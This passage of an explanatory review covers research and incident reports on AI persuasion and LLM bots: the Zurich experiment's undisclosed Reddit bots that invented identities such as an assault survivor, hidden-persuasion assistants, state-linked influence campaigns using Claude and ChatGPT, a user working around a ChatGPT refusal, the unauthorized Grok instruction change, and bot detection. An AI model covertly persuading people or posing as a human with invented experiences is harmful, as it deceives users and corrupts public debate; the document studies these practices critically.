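Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate than among existing supporters.

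In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. They may have been larger because people had less firm opinions about psychedelics than about Trump and Harris. Even the smaller shifts are notable, since Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because moving a point on a scale of support is not the same as changing a vote.

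Lin and colleagues compared 27 rhetorical strategies and also found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of successful persuasion. The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to the facts. David Rand, a senior researcher on both projects, warns in AIhub's *ai chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which users of a social platform usually would not know.

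Neither project compared chatbots with human opponents. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and measured whether the participant moved towards the opponent's side. In half of the set-ups, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

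When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of winning more agreement were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human debater without that information. In comparisons between a debate against GPT-4 and a debate against a person, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The higher odds do not mean that it persuaded 81 per cent more people. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

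The original paper concluded that personalisation had made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew part of that conclusion because of a calculation error. The p-value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was 0.07, not 0.04, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still outperformed human debaters in the experiment, but the information may not be the reason.

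Other results suggest that personalisation adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

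A change of a few points on a questionnaire might have no practical consequences, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions in the United Kingdom. It reports that they could. The chatbots were told to hide their persuasive intent, which makes the experiment more like an encounter with an undisclosed bot. But the participants had signed up for a study and agreed to talk to an AI.

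### Hidden bots on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that limitation by running undisclosed LLM bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, from November 2024 to March 2025. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify that opinion, the poster awards the reply's author a "delta" (Δ).

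The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the bots produced a comment:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the bot. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received a profile of the poster. The community-aligned version ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
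3. For the personalised version, another model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.
4. The bot wrote 16 possible replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The account then posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least 10 minutes.

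The bots commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers left out those that had since been deleted and analysed 478. The last column of the table shows the range of statistical uncertainty.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised bot | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic bot | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned bot | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

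The personalised and generic bots did about equally well, so the profiles again made little difference. The community-aligned bot, which imitated successful comments, had the lowest rate of the three, though it also used a different mix of models.

### What the deltas measure

The gap between bots and people is large, but the comparison is less reliable than the one between the three bots. The researchers assigned posts to the bots at random, whereas human users chose which posts to answer. Many people presumably commented in passing, while every bot comment was the best of 16 drafts on a post that had passed the suitability filter. Speed could also have given the bots an advantage, but according to the abstract, the results held after the researchers accounted for response time.

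Another problem is that more than half of the posts the bots answered were deleted. If posters who rejected the bots' arguments were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would make the bots look more successful than they were. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7 per cent. The comment total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, so this rate is not directly comparable with the human rate of 2.7 per cent, but it does show how much the success rate depends on which comments are counted.

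The comparison favoured the human users in one respect, because the researchers counted a person's opening comment as a success if anyone earned a delta in the discussion below it. The bots' advantage may therefore be real, but the abstract's claim that they were "three to six times" as persuasive is too precise.

A delta is also a poor measure of how far someone's opinion moved. A poster may award one for a complete change of mind or for a single good point, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted. The posters had also asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually receptive. A rate of 18 per cent on this forum does not mean that the same bot would persuade 18 per cent of people in an ordinary political argument.

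### Invented lives

The bots often supported their arguments with experiences they could not have had. The Decoder describes one that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another that said it had worked as a surrogate mother and used this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. The bots claimed an identity in the first person in 42.9 per cent of these comments. They based their authority on personal experience in 64.7 per cent of comments and on formal qualifications in 3.9 per cent. About three quarters of the comments also cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the same forum had found that most human comments made no claim to authority, but Jaidka and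 Ahmed did not compare the bots with people in the same threads.

The researchers also report that 46.1 per cent of comments "targeted" an identity, meaning that they referred to a characteristic such as age, religion or nationality. This figure probably overstates how often the bots tailored a comment to the poster. Some published examples mention teenagers or American tourists because the discussion was about them. A language model coded the comments, and the researchers checked the identity categories in a sample of 100. The released comments are not labelled by bot version, so readers cannot tell from them how the personalised version used its profiles.

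The experiment did not vary whether a bot invented an identity, so its success rates don't show how many deltas depended on one. If a bot changes someone's mind about surrogacy by posing as a surrogate mother and describing an invented experience, it has persuaded them with false testimony. The same argument without a life story might have been less persuasive.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that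 deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports that they also said experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of an attempt to persuade them.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that the researchers had never asked for it. They objected to the false identities and the profiling of users, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. According to The Decoder, they also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a further ethical review. The bots' instructions included the false statement that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

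The researchers were right that paid volunteers who expect persuasion are a poor substitute for unsuspecting users, and nobody can tell from a downloaded discussion whether a new argument would have changed the poster's mind. Neither point explains why the bots had to pose as survivors of sexual assault, or why the researchers could not consult the moderators, who had worked with other research teams before. Retraction Watch also quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would harm the forum even if no single comment hurt anyone.

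The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the project's leader, but it judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit suspended the accounts, and the committee announced stricter reviews that would involve online communities in advance.

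### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a way to study hidden persuasion with people who had consented to take part. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not what it would be about. After four weeks in which they got used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups:

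- In the hidden-persuasion group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income.
- In the control group, the assistant had no such instructions.
- In the overt group, participants used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

The secret instructions allowed the assistant to raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. The researchers chose basic income because it gave the assistant many chances to bring it up and because few Americans have firm views on it.

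Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The overt conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion changed it by 1 point, which could easily have been due to chance.

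After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had come across basic income in their conversations with the assistant. The researchers then gave every group an economics news story and suggested questions about money, and by the end the share had risen to 60 per cent. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

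A survey experiment measures what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. A field experiment also takes into account how rarely it does. We can roughly correct for this by dividing the average effect by the share of people who met the topic:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on the 40 per cent who never encountered the topic. That is plausible but not certain, since an assistant could slant an answer about taxes without mentioning basic income.

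Velez and colleagues made a similar correction with a stricter definition of exposure. They counted people as exposed only if the assistant had argued its assigned side, and estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the overt effect.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. If 60 per cent of the group had held a full overt conversation and the rest none, the average effect would have been about 0.60 × 0.36, or 0.22 standard deviations. The measured effect was much smaller, so the hidden messages must also have been weaker, or their effect must have faded.

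There is some evidence for both. The sentences mentioning basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A passing remark cannot contain the many facts that made the chatbots persuasive in the survey experiments. The overt conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while people in the hidden-persuasion group might have read the assistant's remark weeks earlier. If the overt effect had faded as quickly as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would have remained after a month, which is still at least twice the corrected effect of the hidden persuasion.

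Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but the researchers found no sign that this repetition changed their attitudes more.

A pilot test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. This effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had mostly disappeared by the end of the main experiment. Hidden persuasion can therefore work much better when people have a reason to discuss the topic and stay on it.

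In the main experiment, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using or recommend it, which is a drawback for the company that runs it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make the assistant raise the topic more often or argue harder, and users would then be more likely to notice.

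### From an assistant to a social bot

An assistant has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject, but a social bot can search for threads about basic income and post only there. The Zurich bots replied to people who had just stated an opinion and asked for objections. Their comments had a median length of 226 words, slightly more than the overt conversation devoted to basic income. The low figure from the eight-week experiment therefore probably understates how much a social bot can change the beliefs of someone who reads its whole comment.

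The operator of a social bot also has less to lose than a company that secretly slants its assistant. The company risks its reputation and customers, while the operator can replace a fake account. Ho reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the Zurich researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, but the experiment continued with the other 13. An organised campaign could run many more accounts than the researchers did.

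However, users may not read a bot's comment closely even when it is on topic. On a social platform, nobody pays them to finish a comment or reply to it, and other people may rebut it a few lines down. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a survey. People who join political threads may also be harder to persuade than average, because those who follow politics closely tend to have firmer opinions.

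A public comment can also influence people who read the exchange without joining it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with written messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, reading a 200-word text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) also found that such messages can shift attitudes. A bot may therefore keep much of its influence over people who read its comments but never talk to it.

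That condition matters a great deal in an ordinary feed. If 10,000 people come across a bot's comment, but only 500 read it to the end and each shifts by 7 points, the average shift among all 10,000 is only 0.35 points. Even 7 points may be too high, because participants in the survey experiments read one message without replies from the other side. When Donkers and Ziegler let people browse a network of agents arguing about basic income, they found no clear effect on opinions.

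The Zurich experiment could not provide these numbers because it recorded deltas, not how the comments affected people who read without replying. On a busy forum, a comment's readers may greatly outnumber the one person it answers, so a bot could influence them even if it failed to persuade that person. To measure that influence, researchers would have to survey people who had seen the thread with the bot's comment and compare them with similar people who had seen it without the comment.

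## What have LLM bots done on real platforms so far?

Operators of bots on real platforms decide what the bots argue and to whom, as researchers do in experiments, but covert operators hide what they are doing. Much of the public evidence about covert campaigns comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models and then search social platforms for the resulting posts.

### Three covert campaigns

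Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The business ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. It used Claude to keep the personas consistent, write their replies, and decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post. Anthropic considered this last use especially new.

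The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. This figure appears to count users whom the bots approached, so it does not show how many replied or even noticed. None of the accounts' content went viral; the operator aimed for sustained contact instead and promoted fairly moderate political views. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns but did not confirm a link to any government.

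OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Fish Food, a campaign linked to the Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operators used ChatGPT to write and translate posts for Rybar's own channels. They also generated batches of short English comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not establish how the comments reached those accounts.

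In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and had 57.

The largest operation in the same report relied mainly on models other than ChatGPT. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. This and other progress reports described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran themselves.

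OpenAI found posts that matched the description of the Takaichi campaign, but almost nobody had engaged with them. Among these posts, the most viewed image on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI probably found only part of the material.

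View counts are a poor measure of the operation's other activities, because harassment can hurt its target without reaching a wide audience. The user described spreading a fake obituary of one Chinese dissident and filing thousands of false complaints to get another dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone filed the complaints, but X had restricted the account.

### Other campaigns, and what the companies cannot see

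OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 campaigns stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond their own accounts. Category 3 campaigns reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 campaigns reached mainstream media. OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top of category 3. The table adds two campaigns from the same report, one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and one from its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

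| Campaign | Likely origin | What ChatGPT produced | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan | Articles and comments about an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell | Russia | Articles and posts about African politics, many of the articles credited to an academic who apparently does not exist | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
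| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills in the United States | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed expert community in Israel | Few views on typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of the related Telegram channels | Low 3 |

Trolling Stone and No Bell owe their higher ratings to articles on news sites. Their social media accounts reached very few people.

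These reports are not a representative sample. An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, so it would miss a campaign that ran entirely on an open-weight model. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Investigators may also be catching the clumsier campaigns, in which case low engagement would be less common among undetected ones.

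OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, because it needs them for its business. But it acknowledges in its report that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had, and that there was no sign of a shift in public opinion.

### How a swarm could fake a consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that future campaigns could be much more effective than these. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied ways, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

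The main danger they describe is fabricated consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is often reasonable. If a hundred strangers reach the same conclusion independently, each may have noticed something different, and their mistakes tend to cancel out. But if one operator controls all hundred accounts, together they provide no more evidence than that operator has. A reader who takes them for independent people will give their opinion far too much weight.

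Agents with different voices and habits would be harder to link to one another than the repetitive accounts of older botnets. They could also promote the same idea in communities that normally disagree, making it seem to have support across political lines. Real users who found this apparent support convincing might then repeat the idea.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say the risk of these harms is greatest where ranking algorithms reward coordinated activity and where a platform earns more from engagement than from authenticity. They add that the risk may be lower if people move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets.

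Parts of this picture already exist. The business that Anthropic exposed ran many personas and used a model to make decisions about individual posts. In Trolling Stone, some users generated articles and others generated comments on them, to make interest in the articles look spontaneous. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, writing in October 2026 about risks in Africa, conclude that the necessary components are advancing quickly and becoming easier to obtain, but they find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

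Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues do not count a large amount of AI-generated propaganda as a swarm by itself, nor accounts that merely repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule. Fish Food probably falls outside their definition, because one person's prompts supplied the text for many accounts. The business that used Claude came closer, but Anthropic does not say in its summary whether the accounts changed tactics in response to results, so it is unclear whether the campaign was adaptive. Thousands of agents that test messages on the public and revise their strategy without supervision remain a forecast.

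Models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes fully automated campaigns in those languages less convincing. But the software that platforms use to detect such campaigns is also weaker in those languages, and attackers can hire local people to correct the text.

### Is reach the real obstacle?

A sceptic could reply that governments and companies could already pay people to write propaganda posts, and that the hard part was getting anyone to read them. If so, a model that writes a thousand posts for almost nothing removes a cost that wasn't limiting campaigns.

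The six tweets from Fish Food support this view. All came from the same prompt, yet the most viewed had over 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The comparison shows that AI-generated text alone did not guarantee an audience, but it is limited because the tweets differed in wording and nobody tested them against tweets written by people.

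Older evidence is consistent with this. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content that Russia's Internet Research Agency spread on Twitter in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of a human workforce, which AI could overcome. A new campaign could then post more and adapt faster, but it would not necessarily reach readers outside the small group that saw most of the old campaign's content.

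A bot can, however, reach an existing audience by replying under a popular post, as the undisclosed bots in the University of Zurich's experiment did on a busy forum. It can also reach people indirectly. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, about 36 per cent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that this minority includes many journalists, officials and teachers, who may use radio programmes or conversation to pass on what they read. Listeners would then be even less likely to notice that the original source was a bot.

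Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few visitors. The likely aim is to get the articles into language models' training data, so that chatbots repeat the claims to their users.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents can build an audience, or use an existing one, over months of ordinary-looking activity. Among OpenAI's recent cases, the Telegram channels linked to the International Burke Institute campaign come closest to doing this, but their follower counts do not show how many followers are real or pay attention.

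### Grok in the replies

X's own declared bot, Grok, reaches users easily because they tag it into conversations themselves. Bobek and colleagues collected a random sample of 169,137 such requests and replies from March to May 2025, the first months of the feature.

A language model sorted the requests to Grok by purpose. Over half were for information (36.6 per cent) or to verify a claim (17.8 per cent). Another 12.5 per cent were about debates, for example asking Grok who was right, and 9.9 per cent were jokes. Harassment accounted for only 0.4 per cent. About 80 per cent of requests were replies in an existing thread, and politics was the most common topic.

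Grok usually answered within three minutes, but the median reply had only 44 impressions (times that X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Most replies probably mattered mainly to the person who asked. However, a few answers under very popular posts could account for much of Grok's total audience, and the median would not show this. In the sample, 77 per cent of users tagged Grok only once.

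Bobek and colleagues compared Grok with Community Notes, the system in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that users with differing rating histories find helpful. In 86 per cent of posts that eventually received a visible note, somebody had tagged Grok before the note appeared. The first helpful note typically took 21 hours to appear. Grok's answer tends to arrive much earlier, but it is hidden among the replies, while a note appears prominently on the post itself.

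### Grok's verdicts and corrections

When people ask whether a post is true, it often is, at least in Grok's judgement. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and judged 51.4 per cent of them true.

Grok can publicly confirm that a post is accurate, which Community Notes cannot do. Volunteers may write a note saying so, but X's rules do not allow the note to appear on the post. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on the posts that people had questioned. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts in the final sample had a visible note of any kind.

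Grok's "true" verdicts may be wrong. Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with a model from Perplexity. Where that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, but two language models may make the same mistakes. Grok's answers were also hard to check, since only 30 per cent named a source or gave a link.

Wack and Warren also cite a study by Renault and colleagues that compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok's verdict matched that of a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time. (Bobek and colleagues give 54.5 per cent for the same study.) The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3 per cent of the time, so many of the disagreements may reflect posts that were hard to judge rather than mistakes by Grok.

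Grok may also change how people react to a correction. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that called on Grok or quoted it. The topics included vaccines, climate change and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own correction had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

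Grok may not be the only cause of this large difference. The study counted both asking "Grok, is this true?" and calling a claim a lie as corrections, but the question may sound less confrontational. Different kinds of people may also choose each approach. The study counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, so it would have missed insults aimed at Grok. It also did not examine whether anyone accepted the correction.

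### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The phrase refers to the false claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an organised campaign of extermination. Grok's developer, xAI, said someone had changed the bot's instructions on X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised stricter checks on such changes and began publishing Grok's instructions.

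A covert campaign needs many accounts to spread a message, but here a single change affected a bot that X had built into its platform and people already used. Users noticed quickly because the replies made no sense in context. The change might have lasted much longer if it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa.

Grok was labelled as an AI throughout, but users did not know about the new instruction. If whoever added it wanted to influence users, this was manipulation.

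### The audit of "Explain this post"

X's instructions for Grok are now public, so outsiders can test the effect of individual sentences in them. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for "Explain this post", a button that asks Grok to give context for somebody else's post. They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account.

The researchers sent each of the 78 posts to a Grok 4.1 model five times, with the official instructions and access to web and X searches. Every answer contained three short claims, making 1,170 in all. Another model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

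When the post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported it, 10 per cent opposed it and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and only 4 per cent opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the imbalance in support as

support bias = share of pro-life claims about pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims about pro-choice posts

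Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, by about 24 percentage points (an estimate of 0.24, where 0 would mean it backed both sides equally often). The statistical uncertainty is wide, from 0.09 to 0.38, but the range excludes 0. Grok was also slightly more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one, with an opposition bias of 0.04.

This alone would not prove that the instructions were slanted, because the pro-life posts might, for example, have contained more statements that Grok could find facts to support. The researchers therefore removed each of the four guidelines in turn and ran the same posts again, so the choice of posts could not explain any difference between two versions of the instructions.

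Most of the bias came from one guideline, which told Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional. Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, with an uncertainty range of 0.11 to 0.28. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. An instruction to include only context and background made the answers more neutral, while one about scientific studies made them less neutral.

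The part of the guideline that Tsirtsis and colleagues quote does not mention abortion, so its writer may not have intended to favour either side. Grok may have treated pro-choice views as the mainstream narrative that it should challenge. On another topic, the same words could push it in a different direction. An operator checking a bot's instructions for political bias could easily miss a sentence like this, because its effect depends on what the model associates with it.

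The audit used xAI's developer interface, so answers on X itself may differ. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, and the classification depended on another model's judgement. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not study readers. They simulated how a slant spreads through a network, but used a tool that edits posts, so the simulation cannot show how far the slant in Grok's explanations would spread.

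### From views to opinions

View counts put an upper limit on how many people a campaign's posts could have directly persuaded. A tweet with 57 views cannot have directly persuaded more than 57 people, and a campaign whose posts nearly all have so few views is unlikely to have moved national opinion through them. High counts are less informative. The most successful Fish Food tweet had 150,000 views, but some of these may have come from people who scrolled past it, already agreed with it or saw it more than once.

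Similarly, the records of Grok's conversations show what people asked and what the bot answered, but not whether the answer changed anyone's mind. Someone who tags Grok under a post may want to know whether it is true, or may already be sure and want to embarrass the author. Wack and Warren classed about a quarter of the verification requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Even if opinion changed after a campaign, it would be hard to tell whether the campaign was the cause. The accounts in the Data Center Bandwagon campaign posted links to genuine news about electricity prices. If Americans later became more hostile to data centres, the cause could be the prices themselves or the news coverage. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who did not would not settle this, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

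A finding of no effect also leaves the question open. The study of Russia's 2016 campaign tested for changes in opinions and turnout, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that the campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. A fake consensus might change what people believe their neighbours think before it changes their own opinions. Researchers would have to ask people about this directly, because likes and view counts do not measure it.

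Outsiders can test how an instruction changes a bot's answers by running the same posts with and without it, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, but they cannot test its effect on readers' opinions this way. X could test that effect by showing randomly chosen users explanations written with or without a particular guideline and later surveying both groups about their opinions.

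## Does it help to know that an account is a bot?

People can discount a bot's posts only if they know that a bot wrote them. They might notice this themselves, the platform might detect the account, or the operator might disclose that it is a bot.

### How well people recognise bots

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3 per cent of the posts that people had written, but only 43.0 per cent of those that a language model had altered. They labelled the altered posts human 275 times and AI 276 times, but labelled the human-written posts human three times as often as AI. Readers therefore seem to assume that a person is writing unless something suggests otherwise. This assumption is sensible on a platform where most posts come from people, but undisclosed bots benefit from it.

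Whole conversations are also hard to judge. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) failed to identify the human Reddit discussion in 39 per cent of cases, even though the researchers gave the models no personas and told them only to behave like Reddit users. Participants often remarked that the AI users agreed with one another too much. A persona makes the task harder. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges compared a person with a model playing a humanlike character and took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time.

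Warning people that bots may be present helps them only a little in spotting one. Proma and colleagues, whose bot corrected political beliefs, told all participants that they might meet a bot. Afterwards, 51 per cent of those who had met the bot said they had met one, but so did 22 per cent of those who had seen only human responses. Some of the correct answers must therefore have been guesses.

Groups may be better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews experiments in which individual accuracy approached chance as the technology improved, then looks at a Reddit community whose members examine suspicious media together.

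### What automated detectors look for

An automated detector can use more information than a reader normally sees. TRACE-Bot, the detector that Wang and colleagues built for LLM bots, combines three kinds:

- **Profile:** the account's age, biography, settings, and numbers of followers and posts.
- **Behaviour:** the order in which the account writes original posts, reposts and replies. The software turns this history into a string of letters and compresses it, as a computer compresses a file. A regular pattern such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one, and automated accounts tend to be more regular.
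- **Text:** scores from two existing programs that estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each post. The detector uses the average, the spread and the extremes across all the account's posts, because a score for a single short post is unreliable.

Other detectors look for signs of coordination, such as accounts that post at nearly the same time, or a group of accounts that are densely connected to one another but that few outsiders follow back. These detectors could expose the property developer's forty accounts in the swimming pool dispute even if each looked convincing on its own. But real campaigners also coordinate, so a platform would need further evidence that the accounts were fake.

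TRACE-Bot, a bot detector, classified 98.46 per cent of accounts correctly on one public dataset and 97.50 per cent on another. These results may not carry over to a live platform. In one dataset, the bots date from 2023 but many of the human accounts were collected several years earlier, so the detector could have learned differences between the periods as well as between bots and humans. In the other dataset, the bots came from a simulation.

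### Combining human reports with detectors

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a previously unseen campaign, using a five-day experiment on an imitation social platform with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted positions such as a wealth tax and adjusted their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The paper does not describe them as LLM bots, so its results are better evidence on detecting suspicious behaviour than on detecting machine-written prose.

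Only 86 of the participants were active. At the end of each day, they could report accounts they suspected of being bots. Nobody told them whether they were right, and they showed no clear improvement over the five days. Bots made up 47 per cent of the accounts with one report, 63 per cent of those with two and 86 per cent of those with four, though only seven accounts had exactly four. The main weakness was that participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots.

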